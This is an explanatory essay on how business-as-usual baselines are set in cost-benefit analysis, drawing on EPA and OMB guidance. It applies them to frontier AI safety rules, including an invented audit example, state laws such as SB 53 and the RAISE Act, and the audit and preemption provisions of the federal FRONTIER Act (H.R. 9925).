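# Business-as-usual baselines in cost-benefit analysis of frontier AI safety measures

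## What a business-as-usual baseline is and what may go into it

A business-as-usual baseline is the best projection of how the world would develop under existing policies, without a proposed measure. In cost-benefit analysis, economists add up the measure's benefits and costs to society, in money where they can, before a government decides on it. They count only what the measure would change relative to the baseline. For example, a seat-belt law will save few lives in a country where nearly every driver already wears a seat belt, even if seat belts save many lives there.

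The same arithmetic applies to safety rules for frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Proposed rules would require measures such as independent audits, tests for dangerous capabilities before release, and reports of serious incidents. Some developers already take some of these measures voluntarily. A rule that makes audits compulsory might therefore change a great deal or almost nothing, depending on what developers would have done anyway. Their plans are largely private and can change within weeks, and researchers disagree about whether anyone can build a credible baseline under these conditions. Baselines are much older than AI, though, and most of the working rules for them come from environmental regulation.

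The fullest official account comes from the US Environmental Protection Agency. In the third edition of *Guidelines for Preparing Economic Analyses*, EPA (2024) has analysts describe two futures. The baseline is the future without the proposed rule, and the policy scenario is the same projection with the rule added. Expected harm means the possible losses in a given future, each weighted by its probability. In those terms the calculation runs:

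Incremental benefit = expected harm in the baseline − expected harm in the policy scenario

Incremental cost = cost of precautions in the policy scenario − cost of precautions in the baseline

Net benefit = incremental benefit − incremental cost

Money that firms would have spent anyway drops out of the sum, just as harm that they would have prevented anyway does.

Milford's *Counting the Benefits of Clean Air Regulations* (summer 2026) describes how the agency has done this for air pollution. Its analysts run an air-quality model with baseline emissions, then run it again with lower emissions from the power plants or cement kilns that the rule would cover. The difference between the two runs is the estimated fall in people's exposure to ozone and fine particles. From that they estimate the deaths and illnesses avoided, and then their value in money. Recent rules used $12 million for each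 statistical life. The agency doesn't know how many new plants companies will build, or where, but it uses the same guess to estimate both benefits and costs, which reduces the effect of an error. An error about what firms would have done anyway can distort the result more, because it may change benefits and costs by different proportions.

### With and without, not before and after

EPA says analysts must compare the world with the rule to the world without it, over the same future years. Comparing conditions before and after the rule would also count changes that would have happened anyway. Suppose factories emit 100 tonnes of a pollutant this year. The industry is growing, so five years from now they would emit 130 tonnes a year without a rule and 110 tonnes with one. Someone who compared before and after would see annual emissions rise by 10 tonnes and conclude that the rule had failed,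 even though emissions would be 20 tonnes higher without it.

A before-and-after comparison can also overstate a rule's benefits. If an industry is declining or moving overseas, its emissions will fall whatever the regulator does, and the comparison wrongly counts that fall as a benefit of the rule. A proper baseline includes the decline, so the rule's incremental benefits and costs are both smaller than they would be in a stable industry.

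A baseline of "policies already in place" still changes over time. If a law phases in over several years, the baseline has to include each stage. If a proposed rule would extend a programme that is due to expire, the baseline may be a world in which the programme ends. Population, prices, technology and consumer habits also change. EPA expects profit-seeking firms to adopt cheap, useful practices on their own as they learn about them from one another, and it wants evidence before an analyst credits a rule with savings that firms could have had without it. It also says that analysts should not assume rapid invention in pollution control and none elsewhere, and that they should choose a likely future over an extreme one.

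A baseline may still look like today, but the analyst then has to defend it like any other forecast. Dale Whittington, who commented on the American guidance, uses the term "dynamic baselines". For frontier AI, a baseline that held present conditions fixed would leave out at least two changes. More capable models could raise expected harm, and better safety practice could lower it.

### Circular A-4 and the Green Book

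Circular A-4, issued by the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB), gives instructions for the whole US federal government, whereas EPA's guidelines cover only that agency. In the more detailed version, *Circular No. A-4* (2023), OMB asked for a "no-action" baseline, which is a reasonable forecast of the world without the regulation, grounded in theory and in evidence about current trends. If the harm is getting worse, the baseline must include that worsening, which may raise the rule's estimated benefits, its costs, or both.

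That version is no longer in force. The White House's *Executive Order 14192* (2025), which President Trump signed on 31 January 2025, directed OMB to revoke it and reinstate the circular of September 2003. OMB did so that February (*Ensuring Durability and Objectivity in Regulatory Analysis*, 2025), and the 2003 text has been in force since. That text had already guided agencies for 20 years when Hay and Xie (2023) compared it with the draft replacement in *Circular A-4*. Its merits are still disputed. Cordes (2026), one of the eight peer reviewers of the 2023 draft, supports an update, with caveats, in *Revision of Circular A-4 Is Warranted to Reflect the Advances in Scholarship*.

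The reversal changed little for baselines. The 2003 circular also asks for the best assessment of how the world would look without the proposed action, and OMB said in 2023 that the baseline had always meant this. EPA (2010), written under the 2003 circular, defines the baseline in nearly the same words as EPA (2024). Withdrawing the 2023 text mostly removed detail, some of which appears below because it shows how officials reasoned about hard cases.

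The UK Treasury's Green Book, the British government's manual for appraising policies, uses the phrase "business as usual". Its 2022 edition defines this as the continuation of current arrangements, as if the proposal were not to go ahead. It adds that business as usual does not mean doing nothing, since carrying on as before has consequences and costs of its own. British and American analysts are therefore making the same comparison, between outcomes with the proposal and outcomes without it. But read literally, "current arrangements" suggests unchanging conditions more than the American wording does, so an analyst using the Green Book may assume that a firm's present conduct will continue without asking whether it will.

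Agencies' practice can differ from written guidance. In January 2026 EPA issued final emission standards for stationary combustion turbines, which some companies use to power data centres. It estimated the standards' cost to industry but not their health benefits, saying that its earlier figures had given the public a false sense of precision. Milford calls this a sharp change from past practice. An agency that takes this approach still needs a baseline for estimating costs, but its analysis contains no figure for benefits. The reasoning would be hard to confine to air pollution. One of the studies behind EPA's earlier estimates followed 68.5 million Medicare enrollees. If evidence of that kind is too uncertain to put in figures, then so is any evidence about the harm that AI audits prevent.

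### What goes in and what stays out

Under EPA's rules, what belongs in a baseline depends on whether it would happen without the proposed rule and how sure the analyst can be of that.

Analysts include final rules in the baseline, even those not yet in full effect, and assume that firms will obey them. On 10 March 2005, for example, EPA finalised the Clean Air Interstate Rule, aimed mainly at sulphur dioxide and nitrogen oxides. Five days later it issued the Clean Air Mercury Rule for coal-fired power plants. The equipment needed to meet the interstate rule also lowers mercury emissions. Because the interstate rule was already final, analysts included those mercury reductions in the mercury rule's baseline, which left a much smaller reduction to attribute to the mercury rule. Had EPA issued the rules in the opposite order, the mercury reductions common to both would have been attributed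 to the mercury rule.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the interstate rule alone would remove 20 tonnes of mercury and the mercury rule alone would remove 30, including everything the interstate rule would catch. Together they would remove 30. If the interstate rule comes first, it gets credit for 20 tonnes and the mercury rule for 10. If the mercury rule comes first, it gets credit for all 30 and the interstate rule for none. Either order satisfies what EPA calls the adding-up condition, which requires the benefits of several rules analysed separately to sum to the benefits of the same rules analysed as one. Costs are treated the same way, so spending needed for the earlier rule does not count against the later one. EPA concedes that no order is theoretically correct when agencies develop rules at the same time. Analysts should state the order they chose and, where a lot depends on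 it, try another. Because the credit a rule receives depends partly on this order, nobody should read it as a measure of how well the rule works.

An imminent rule belongs in the baseline only if it will take effect before the rule under study and the analyst knows its requirements and effects with a high degree of certainty. Proposed rules stay out of the primary baseline because the agency may never finalise them, or may finalise them late or in a very different form. In its 2023 circular, OMB was somewhat more permissive and told agencies to reflect proposals they were reasonably certain to finalise before the rule under study. Where there is serious doubt about an anticipated rule, EPA allows a second baseline that includes it. EPA also makes an exception for an industry that is certain to come under some other control, for instance by court order, and includes that control in the baseline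 even before it begins.

Deciding which actions by other governments to include takes more judgment. The baseline includes final state regulations, but a state's legal duty to regulate is not enough by itself. When EPA sets water-quality standards for a state that has failed to set its own, the baseline assumes that the state will continue not to act, since that is the agency's reason for stepping in. An analyst may include compliance with an international agreement only after showing that firms would meet the standard without any action by the agency. Much the same applies to a frontier developer's voluntary safety pledge. The pledged practice belongs in the baseline only if there is good evidence that the developer would follow through.

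The baseline excludes some policies that are already in place. In 2023, OMB told agencies that they should generally measure the first rule under a new statute against a world without the statute, because otherwise the law's effects might not appear in any analysis. It treated informal guidance similarly. An agency was to compare a new rule with the world under the last regulation, as though no guidance had been issued since, and to show separately what the rule added to the guidance. The aim was to describe the whole change the government was making, including the part it had already made through guidance.

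By default, the baseline assumes full compliance, meaning that everyone follows the rules already in force. EPA's main reason for this is to avoid double counting. Suppose a regulator tightens an emission limit three times, and each time analysts assume that firms are breaking the old limit but will obey the new one. The analysts will credit each rule with some of the same reductions, and the three benefit estimates will add up to more than the actual benefit.

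Assuming full compliance can also hide the problem that a rule is meant to solve. In the 1980s drivers were putting leaded petrol into cars built for unleaded, which was part of the reason EPA banned lead in petrol. A baseline in which every driver used the right fuel would have obscured much of the value of the ban. For such cases EPA recommends a current-practice baseline, based on what firms and people actually do, with evidence from monitors, inspections or enforcement. In 2010 EPA told analysts to consult their managers and the agency's lawyers before testing anything less than full compliance, but by 2024 it wanted them to examine under-compliance whenever the evidence supported it. For an industry that no one has regulated before, EPA suggests borrowing compliance rates from similar rules for similar firms. In its 2008 rule on lead paint in renovation work, it assumed 75 per cent compliance,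 based on the building trade's record with earlier health and safety rules. It is not obvious which industry's compliance rates would be a suitable model for frontier AI.

Firms can also do more than the law requires. Some leave a safety margin to avoid breaking a limit by accident, and for others the cheapest way to comply exceeds the requirement. Some act voluntarily to please the public, lower their legal risks or keep regulators away. EPA lets analysts count such over-compliance in the baseline if they expect it to continue without the new rule. Analysts can assume that current practice will continue unless there is reason to think it will change. EPA acknowledges that voluntary action is often hard to measure, and warns that if firms joined a voluntary programme because they feared regulation, a new rule could change whether they stay in it.

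With pollution, the common worry is that practice falls short of the law, so a current-practice baseline includes more harm than a full-compliance one. In frontier AI, where few laws bind developers and some take precautions anyway, the current-practice baseline includes less harm. A baseline that assumed developers did only what the law requires would leave out most of their existing safety work and credit that work to a new rule.

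A firm may also act early, for example by installing equipment or commissioning an audit, because it expects a rule that is not yet final. The rule caused the action, so the costs and benefits belong in the policy scenario, even though they come before the rule. Leaving them in the baseline understates the rule's effects. EPA normally starts the comparison when a rule becomes final or takes effect. If firms changed their behaviour substantially before then, the analyst may start from the date the agency proposed the rule or the date the authorising law was signed. The analyst must then separate what firms did because of the coming rule from what they did for other reasons, which EPA says "will likely be difficult to do". A further problem is that firms may time their precautions to influence the regulator.

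### The audit example

A small invented case shows how much can hang on these choices. None of its figures is an estimate of anything real.

Suppose that expected harm from frontier AI would be $10bn a year with no audits, and that independent safety audits of every frontier developer would cut this by $4bn a year and cost $3bn a year. A government proposes to require these audits, but developers who account for half the risk already commission them voluntarily. Auditing those developers costs $0.6bn a year and prevents $2bn of harm. Auditing the rest would cost $2.4bn a year and prevent another $2bn. For simplicity, assume that compulsory audits work as well as voluntary ones and that auditing one developer does not change the risk from another.

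The value of the rule now depends on what the developers who already commission audits would do if the government did not adopt it.

| | They would continue | They would stop |
|---|---|---|
| Expected harm in the baseline | $8bn | $10bn |
| Expected harm in the policy scenario | $6bn | $6bn |
| Incremental benefit | $2bn | $4bn |
| Incremental cost | $2.4bn | $3bn |
| Net benefit | −$0.4bn | +$1bn |

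In both columns, the policy scenario is that every developer has an audit and expected harm is $6bn. The verdict on the rule differs only because the baseline differs.

Voluntary adoption by itself changes the size of a rule's net benefit but does not reverse its sign. Suppose that audits cost $1.5bn for each of the two groups. If the voluntary audits would continue without the rule, the rule adds $2bn of benefit for $1.5bn of cost, a net benefit of $0.5bn. If they would stop, the net benefit is $1bn, as before. More generally, if a share *s* of both the total benefit *B* and the total cost *C* is already in the baseline, the rule's net benefit is (1 − *s*) × (*B* − *C*), which is positive whenever *B* is greater than *C* and some developers remain to be covered.

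The sign can change only when adoption is selective, so that the developers already in the baseline account for a different share of the costs than of the benefits. Here they account for half the benefit and a fifth of the cost. The rule's net benefit turns negative once the remaining audits cost more than the $2bn of benefit still to gain, which happens when developers that already audit account for less than $1bn of the $3bn total cost. EPA makes the same point about noncompliance, noting that the analyst's assumption about compliance can change the sign of net benefits if firms disobey a rule mainly where obeying is costly, but is less likely to if disobedience isn't systematically related to cost. There is some reason to expect selective adoption among AI developers too, since a firm free to choose will more readily take on an audit that costs it little.

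The $1bn gain combines the results for two groups of developers. Auditing those who do not yet commission audits loses $0.4bn in either column. Auditing those who already do gains $1.4bn, but this counts as a gain from the rule only if they would otherwise stop. In that case, a narrower rule binding only these developers, for whom audits are cheap, would gain $1.4bn, compared with $1bn for the universal rule. If they would continue regardless, the narrower rule would have no benefits or costs.

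Neither of the two common ways of building a baseline takes account of the developers' intentions. A baseline built only from legal duties contains no audits, because no law in the example requires them, and it produces the right-hand column. A baseline that carries current practice forward unchanged includes the audits and produces the left-hand column. Evidence about why the developers commission audits could help analysts choose between the two. A developer whose insurer insists on an audit will probably go on having one, but a developer that commissions audits only because it expects the rule may stop if the government drops the plan. In that case, its present audits count as early action, and their costs and benefits are attributed to the rule.

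## How official analyses of AI rules have set their baselines

The audit example treats expected harm without the rule as a known figure. Governments that have analysed AI rules since 2021 have mostly not tried to estimate it. Instead, they have projected how fast the AI industry would grow or estimated how many hours firms would spend on compliance. These analyses give some information about costs but very little about how much safety work developers would do without a rule, which determines whether the net benefit in the audit example is positive or negative.

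### Britain and the European Union

The most detailed of these baselines comes from Frontier Economics' *Evidence to Support the Analysis of Impacts for AI Governance* (2023), a study for the UK's Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport. It compares having a central regulator enforce rules close to those in the EU's draft AI Act with having existing regulators each deal with AI in their own sector. The consultants measured both options against a baseline in which Britain passed no new AI rules and left its other regulation broadly unchanged, while other countries began to regulate AI, starting with the EU.

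European legislators were still debating the AI Act in March 2023, and EPA's rules would exclude a law at that stage from the primary baseline. Including the Act in the baseline hardly affected the British figures, because the consultants assumed the same foreign rules in all three scenarios. The only effect they expected in the baseline was friction in trade between Britain and the EU, which they discussed but did not quantify.

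The baseline figures describe the AI market. In the annexes, Frontier Economics started from a survey-based estimate that British businesses spent £16.7bn on AI in 2020. Because 40 per cent of firms were directing their spending to in-house development, the consultants counted 60 per cent of the money as sales by specialist AI firms, which treats a share of firms as a share of spending. They attributed 78 per cent of those sales to British suppliers, based on imports in the digital sector as a whole. This put the British AI industry's revenues at £7.8bn in 2020, growing by about 13 per cent a year to £11.4bn in 2023 and then by about 9 per cent a year to £24.4bn in 2032. The consultants attributed 28 per cent of the growth to new firms and the rest to firms adding products. The split affects costs because a firm would have to comply separately for each type of product.

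The projection was already old when it appeared. According to the annexes, the main report dates from May 2022, and the market forecast behind the projection dates from December 2021. The baseline does change from year to year, as EPA asks, but its growth path predates OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in November 2022 and the large change in the industry that followed.

The model does not include harm. Frontier Economics judged that nobody could yet quantify the benefits of preventing it, and discussed discrimination, social manipulation and similar harms in a separate chapter without figures. Because the model measures the revenue of AI firms, it shows a ban on a harmful product as a loss and leaves out the ban's benefits. The consultants found that prohibitions would reduce the value of the AI market far more than any other measure, but also called them the main tool for preventing harm. They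 asked readers not to rely on the figures alone.

The analysts did allow for current practice when they described costs. They noted that many AI businesses already had procedures that covered some or all of what the proposed rules required, and would need to act only where those procedures fell short. To allow for current practice in the benefits too, the analysts would have needed to know how much harm the procedures were already preventing.

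The European Commission published its proposal for the AI Act in April 2021, with an impact assessment of five regulatory options. According to Frontier Economics, the assessment concentrated on regulatory costs, and the study behind it calculated only total compliance costs. Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, asked for a review of the assessment because he thought it gave too little attention to small firms and investment. A review on those grounds would have produced a fuller account of costs, but no estimate of the harm expected without the Act.

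The assessment has a larger gap for frontier developers. The 2021 proposal sorted AI systems by intended use into banned, high-risk, limited-risk and all other uses, and did not single out general-purpose models. Legislators added duties for those models after ChatGPT's release. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a 2026 comparison of frontier AI laws by the Washington think tank CSIS, lists four duties for developers of the most capable models: evaluating them, assessing and reducing their risks, reporting serious incidents and maintaining cybersecurity. The Commission's 2021 figures predate these duties, so they offer no baseline for the part of the Act that matters most to frontier AI.

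### Hours and dollars in the United States

American analyses have also concentrated on costs. Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that generally favours light regulation, collected two of them in *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?* (2025). One covers a 2024 proposal by the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which would have required companies with AI models or computing clusters above set technical thresholds to report to the bureau every quarter and answer its follow-up questions within 30 days. The bureau expected the rule to cover between zero and 15 companies and estimated that they would spend a total of 5,000 hours a year on its survey, but it did not convert the hours into dollars.

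An hours estimate of this kind measures only paperwork. An analyst can't use it to tell whether the reports would lead anyone to prevent harm, or what the bureau would have learned from developers without them. The US Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA) also told the bureau that the estimate was far too low. The chief executive of a company that helps shops accept cryptocurrency put the cost at $570,000 to $815,500 a year for each company. If 15 companies shared the 5,000 hours equally, each would spend about 333 hours, and her lower figure would work out at about $1,700 an hour, so she evidently expected the work to take much longer.

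California's analysis covered privacy rules for businesses in general. The rules require a business to assess the risks of certain uses of personal data and to let people opt out of automated decisions about matters such as housing and jobs. Economists from Berkeley Economic Advising and Research and California State University prepared the official assessment. They did not know how many of the 52,326 businesses subject to the state's privacy law would have to comply with the new provisions, so they calculated costs for a quarter, half and all of them.

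For the risk assessments, they allowed each business 120 hours in the first year at an average wage of $56.40, or $6,768. This gave first-year totals of $89m, $177m and $354m in the three scenarios, which they averaged to get $207m. Using the average amounts to assuming that 58 per cent of businesses are covered. For automated decisions, they allowed 240 to 360 hours of programmers' time and estimated a cost of $835m. They expected each cost to fall to between 15 and 30 per cent of the first-year figure in later years.

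The economists said that their estimates of hours for automated decisions came from their "own understanding of the regulatory delta". The phrase seems to mean the gap between what the law already required and what the new rules would require, which would make existing legal duties the baseline. In the calculation as Rinehart sets it out, every covered business faces the same range of hours, even though a company that already lets customers opt out would have less to do than one that doesn't. The three scenarios vary the number of businesses covered but not each one's starting point.

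Rinehart thinks the official figures are too low, and objects in particular to the averaging. He argues that if a rule may apply to every business, the top estimate should assume that it does. His own ten-year totals are hard to accept. He uses the official numbers to put the risk-assessment provision at $4bn to $7bn, but those numbers are $207m in the first year and at most $62m in each of the next nine, which adds up to less than $0.8bn even before discounting.

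He also asked the chatbots ChatGPT, Claude and Grok to act as a compliance officer and estimate the hours each rule would take. Their estimates for the first year were as follows.

| Rule | Official hours per company | Claude and Grok | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, risk assessments | 120 | 400–580 | 90–250 |
| California, automated decisions | 240–360 | 450–730 | 80–300 |
| Commerce Department reports | 333 | 1,140 (Claude), 380 (Grok) | 280 |

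Rinehart concludes that officials may systematically underestimate compliance costs, but the table is weak evidence for that. ChatGPT's figure for the Commerce rule is below the official one, and its range for automated decisions is mostly lower too. Claude's figure for the Commerce rule is four times ChatGPT's. The chatbots had no records of actual compliance work to draw on, and Rinehart had none to check their answers against. Where their cost estimates for later years are consistently above the official ones, the consistency may come from similar training data, including companies' published complaints about regulation. Rinehart calls all the estimates "heroic" and offers them as a gut check.

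The official figure for the Commerce rule, 333 hours per company, is uncertain because Rinehart got it by dividing the bureau's total of 5,000 hours by 15, the most companies the bureau expected. If the bureau based its total on four or five companies, its estimate per company would be about the same as Claude's.

There is better evidence that official estimates are wrong, though not always in the same direction. In 2018 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reviewed 200 estimates of paperwork. Rinehart reports that one was too low by as much as $270m and another too high by more than 12 million hours.

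The wording of Rinehart's request matters more for the baseline than the choice of chatbot. He asked how many hours a company would need to comply, which gives the total cost of compliance. That total overstates the incremental cost for a frontier developer that already tests its models and publishes the results.

### What a baseline would contain in December 2026

None of these analyses covers the laws that now bind frontier developers in the United States, which come from state legislatures. CSIS compares the duties, thresholds and deadlines in six state bills, including those that passed, but cites no estimate of the harm any of them would prevent. Instructions such as Circular A-4 apply to federal agencies writing rules, so a state legislature can pass a safety law without anyone estimating its benefits. An analyst assessing a new rule today would first have to sort the existing measures.

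| Status in December 2026 | Examples | Treatment under EPA's rules |
|---|---|---|
| In force | California's SB 53; the EU AI Act's duties on general-purpose models | Include, normally assuming full compliance |
| Enacted, with a later start | New York's RAISE Act (January 2027); audits under Illinois' SB 315 (2028); the EU's high-risk duties (December 2027 and August 2028) | Include from the start date |
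| Pending or proposed | H.R. 9925 in Congress; Anthropic's model for legislation | Leave out of the primary baseline |
| Voluntary | White House Accord (September 2026); Seoul commitments (May 2024); the EU's code of practice | Include the practice if there is good evidence that firms will follow through |

SB 53 requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks, among other things. CSIS says the law starts in January 2027, but it took effect in January 2026, and it is final whichever date is used. Legislators included an outside audit requirement in earlier versions of both SB 53 and the RAISE Act but removed it from the final ones, so developers must disclose whether they used outside evaluators but need not use any. Illinois kept the requirement, so its law accounts for most of what American law adds to the baseline for a rule about audits, though only from 2028.

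The EU's code of practice is harder to fit into a baseline. The AI Act allows developers to evaluate their own models. The code, which developers may choose to sign, calls for outside evaluators but lets a signatory do without them if its model is similar to one already considered safe or if it cannot find adequate experts. A careful analyst would include the Act's duties in the baseline as law and treat outside evaluation as a voluntary practice of signatories, except where the code lets them skip it.

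Anthropic's Frontier Model Transparency Framework is a recommendation to legislators and has no legal force, so the primary baseline does not assume it will become law. It may still be useful as evidence of which requirements Anthropic finds easy to accept.

The newest entry is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump signed on 29 September 2026 with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The Associated Press reported that month, in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Nobody can enforce it in court. If the signatories carry it out, the largest American developers will have outside auditors whether or not a new law requires them, and the audit example will look more like its left-hand column, where the rule loses money. Two months after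 the signing, there is little record of whether they are carrying it out. Anthropic and OpenAI have also promised to host embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a company, and that promise is hard to judge for the same reason.

A law listed in the table may not operate as written. The AI Act's duties on high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or credit decisions, were due to begin on 2 August 2026. Six days earlier, an amending law known as the Digital Omnibus came into force and postponed them to 2 December 2027 or, for a later group, 2 August 2028 (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, *The National Law Review*, July 2026). An analyst working that spring who followed EPA's default and included every final rule from its legal start date would have counted in the baseline 16 months of protection that Europeans did not get. EPA's exception for rules likely to change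 covers proposals but not enacted laws that legislators are in the process of postponing, although an analyst could run a second baseline to cover that case.

Colorado went further and replaced its law. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026), xAI and the US Justice Department had both sued over the state's 2024 AI Act. Before any court ruled, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement in May 2026 that relies on giving people notice. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, said the change removed many important safety and testing requirements. Neither the European postponement nor the Colorado law is mainly about frontier models, but they show that a baseline of "policies already in place" can also be a forecast, and that forecast can be wrong.

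### Laws that follow industry practice

CSIS finds that the most demanding frontier AI bills failed, while more modest ones that mirror what industry already does became law. California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely and placed duties on the companies that supply computing power. None of the newer bills in California, Illinois, Michigan or New York includes the shutdown requirement. Legislators also removed a provision in an early version of the RAISE Act that would have banned developers from releasing models that posed too high a risk. The remaining rules mostly require developers to write a safety framework, assess and reduce risks under it, and publish it, at least in redacted form.

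If this finding is correct, and developers would keep to their present practice without the law, the law's incremental benefits are small. Such a law is also easier to pass, since the companies affected have little to object to. The bills that would have changed the most met the strongest opposition, so a bill's easy passage may be a rough sign that its benefits are already in the baseline.

CSIS also gives reasons to treat the finding with some caution. A company may have a poor framework or fail to follow it. SaferAI, a group that rates companies' risk management, gave the best company a score of 34 per cent. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation that campaigns on AI risk, found in 2025 that only three of seven firms reported substantial testing for dangerous capabilities linked to large-scale risks. A law that made the others test would prevent harm that a baseline of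 typical industry practice would wrongly count as already prevented. Analysts need to know what each developer does, because a law that matches the best developers' practice will still change what the others do.

It is also unclear whether industry practice shaped the laws or the laws shaped industry practice. According to CSIS, companies and governments have developed their rules together since 2023, and many of the same people have advised on several of them. Developers may therefore have adopted some practices in response to laws they expected. EPA would attribute those practices to the law as early action.

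Other valuable conduct lies outside the new laws. In April 2026 Anthropic chose not to release its Mythos model to the public because the model was so good at finding weaknesses in software, and gave access only to selected organisations. CSIS points out that no authority could have compelled that decision and that another company might have decided differently. A baseline has to include some estimate of how often developers will show such restraint, even though no state law requires it.

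### The audit duties in H.R. 9925

A bill before Congress, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), resembles the rule in the audit example. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it on 23 July 2026. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows no action since the bill's referral to two House committees that day. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would impose two separate audit duties.

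A large frontier developer would have to hire an outside auditor every year to check whether it was complying with its own published framework. A developer counts as large if it has revenues above $50m and has spent at least $1bn on AI development over the previous three years. The first audit would be due within a year of enactment. A very large developer, with revenues above $5bn and at least $10bn in spending over the same period, would also have to hire an independent verification organisation licensed by the Commerce Department. That organisation would judge whether the framework and the developer's safety measures were adequate, and report at least every six months.

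A developer with a weak framework can pass a compliance audit by following that framework. Illinois will require outside audits from 2028. If the federal bill passed in spring 2027, it would require its first compliance audits by spring 2028, so it would bring audits forward by little or no time for developers covered by both. It would add more for developers the state laws do not cover. SB 53 and the RAISE Act apply to developers with revenues of at least $500m a year, whereas the federal threshold would also cover a young company that had raised and spent billions but sold very little.

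The adequacy assessments are more likely to produce incremental benefits, because less of the baseline resembles them. CSIS reports that Virginia and Connecticut have recently enacted the same model of independent verification, so an analyst would have to check how much those laws require. The Commerce Department would have 180 days to write licensing rules, and the duty would begin a year after it licensed the first organisation able to take on the work. If the department took the full 180 days, the duty would begin about eighteen months after enactment at the earliest, so the analyst would have to project the baseline at least that far.

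An assessment prevents harm only if someone acts on it. Under the bill, a developer that receives recommendations must say within 14 days what it has done or intends to do about them, and the verifier must then give an opinion on whether that is enough. The audit section does not itself require the developer to follow each recommendation, but the Commerce Department's rules are to specify when corrective action becomes mandatory. If the verifier finds an imminent catastrophic risk, it must refer the case to the Secretary of Commerce, who could suspend the model. An estimate of benefits would need the probability that verifiers find problems the developer would have missed or ignored, and the probability that the developer then fixes them.

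The bill's own standard would not supply that estimate, because a model can meet the standard without anyone comparing expected harm with and without a given safeguard. Verifiers would ask whether safety measures are good enough for a model's total expected benefits to outweigh its total catastrophic risk, which is different from a cost-benefit analysis of each measure. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model will bring benefits of $50bn and carries expected catastrophic harm of $10bn, so it meets the standard. A further safeguard that cost $1bn and cut the expected harm to $4bn would have a net benefit of $5bn, but the standard, read literally, would not require it.

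If Congress passed the bill, the Commerce Department would have to write detailed rules under it. Those rules might appear to add very little if the baseline already included the statute, and OMB's 2023 advice on first rules under a new statute is no longer in force.

#### Federal preemption

The ninth section of the July text would also bar states from adopting or enforcing laws that place "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning risk disclosure, third-party auditing or incident reporting. This changes the calculation more than any of the audit details. The sponsors' *Section-by-Section Summary* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) names SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as examples of laws the clause targets. The word "new" makes it debatable whether the clause covers existing laws, such as an Illinois audit duty that passed in 2026 but begins in 2028.

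Overriding state law with federal law in this way is called preemption. The baseline should include the overridden state laws that would otherwise have stayed in force, and the policy scenario should replace them with the federal rule.

In the audit example, suppose a state law requires every frontier developer to have an audit from 2028, so that expected harm in the baseline is $6bn a year. A federal law that replaced those audits with equally good ones would leave harm at $6bn, so its incremental benefit would be zero. If the federal audits were less thorough and prevented $3bn of harm instead of $4bn, harm would rise to $7bn and the incremental benefit would be −$1bn. An analyst who left the state law out of the baseline and assumed no voluntary audits would credit this weaker federal law with a $3bn benefit. If instead the state audits prevented $3bn of harm and the federal ones $4bn,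 the incremental benefit would be $1bn.

Developers would also save money by dealing with one set of rules, and those savings belong in the calculation. CCIA, the trade group that objected to the Commerce Department's estimate, has published a much larger figure for preemption. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports CCIA's estimate that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600bn through 2035. About $561bn of this would be extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption. The estimate therefore depends on a baseline, built on CCIA's own assumptions, in which state laws slow adoption considerably. It also covers all state AI laws, most of which have nothing to do with frontier safety.

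The sponsors may end up disagreeing over the clause. On 19 November Trahan published an outline of a revised bill with "floor preemption", which would preserve state laws that are more protective than the federal one. In the example above, the thorough state audits would remain in force, so the $1bn loss could not occur. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Obernolte has not agreed to the changes and that Trahan may go ahead without him. As of 29 November she had not released the full text.

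Trahan's party, the Democrats, won the House in November, and Keith (2026), in *Energy and Commerce Committee Faces New Direction After Midterm Elections*, expects Frank Pallone, a Democrat, to take over the committee with the main responsibility for the bill next year. H.R. 9925 will lapse unless it passes before the present Congress ends in early January, so Trahan would have to introduce her version as a new bill. Someone analysing her version today would know most of the state laws that belong in the baseline, but not which of them would survive in the policy scenario.

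## The view that ordinary methods are enough

An analyst studying the federal bill would have to work with state laws that may not survive, regulations that nobody has written yet and developers whose intentions are private. Regulators in other industries have faced these problems. On one view, frontier AI therefore needs no special treatment, and analysts should build the best baseline they can support with evidence and credit an AI rule only with what it adds, as they would for a rule about cars or power plants.

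*Baselines* (Ellig and Broughel, 2012) sets out the reasoning as it applies to regulation in general. It was published by the Mercatus Center, a research centre at George Mason University that tends to favour markets over regulation, years before governments began to write rules for frontier AI. Ellig and Broughel define a baseline much as EPA does, and they want the regulating agency to support it with its own data or published research.

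Like EPA, they worry mainly about crediting a rule with changes that would happen anyway. They point out that after an accident at one plant, other companies may examine their own plants and make changes before there is any rule. Similarly, a serious incident at one AI developer might lead the others to tighten their safeguards before any government acted.

A baseline can also suggest that a rule is unnecessary. In 2012 EPA analysed limits on greenhouse gases from new coal-fired power plants. It expected nobody to build such a plant in the period it studied, so it concluded that the limits would have no costs and no benefits. Ellig and Broughel praise the analysis but ask "why issue a regulation at all?" They would have preferred EPA to wait and see. The same question arises for the state AI laws that, according to CSIS, mostly mirror what developers already do.

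EPA answered that the rule would bring net benefits if conditions changed and companies built coal plants after all. The strength of that argument depends on how fast a regulator could react. A company needs years to plan and build a power plant, so EPA would have had time to write a rule. An AI developer can drop a safeguard in weeks, but the adequacy assessments in H.R. 9925 might not begin until eighteen months after Congress passed the bill.

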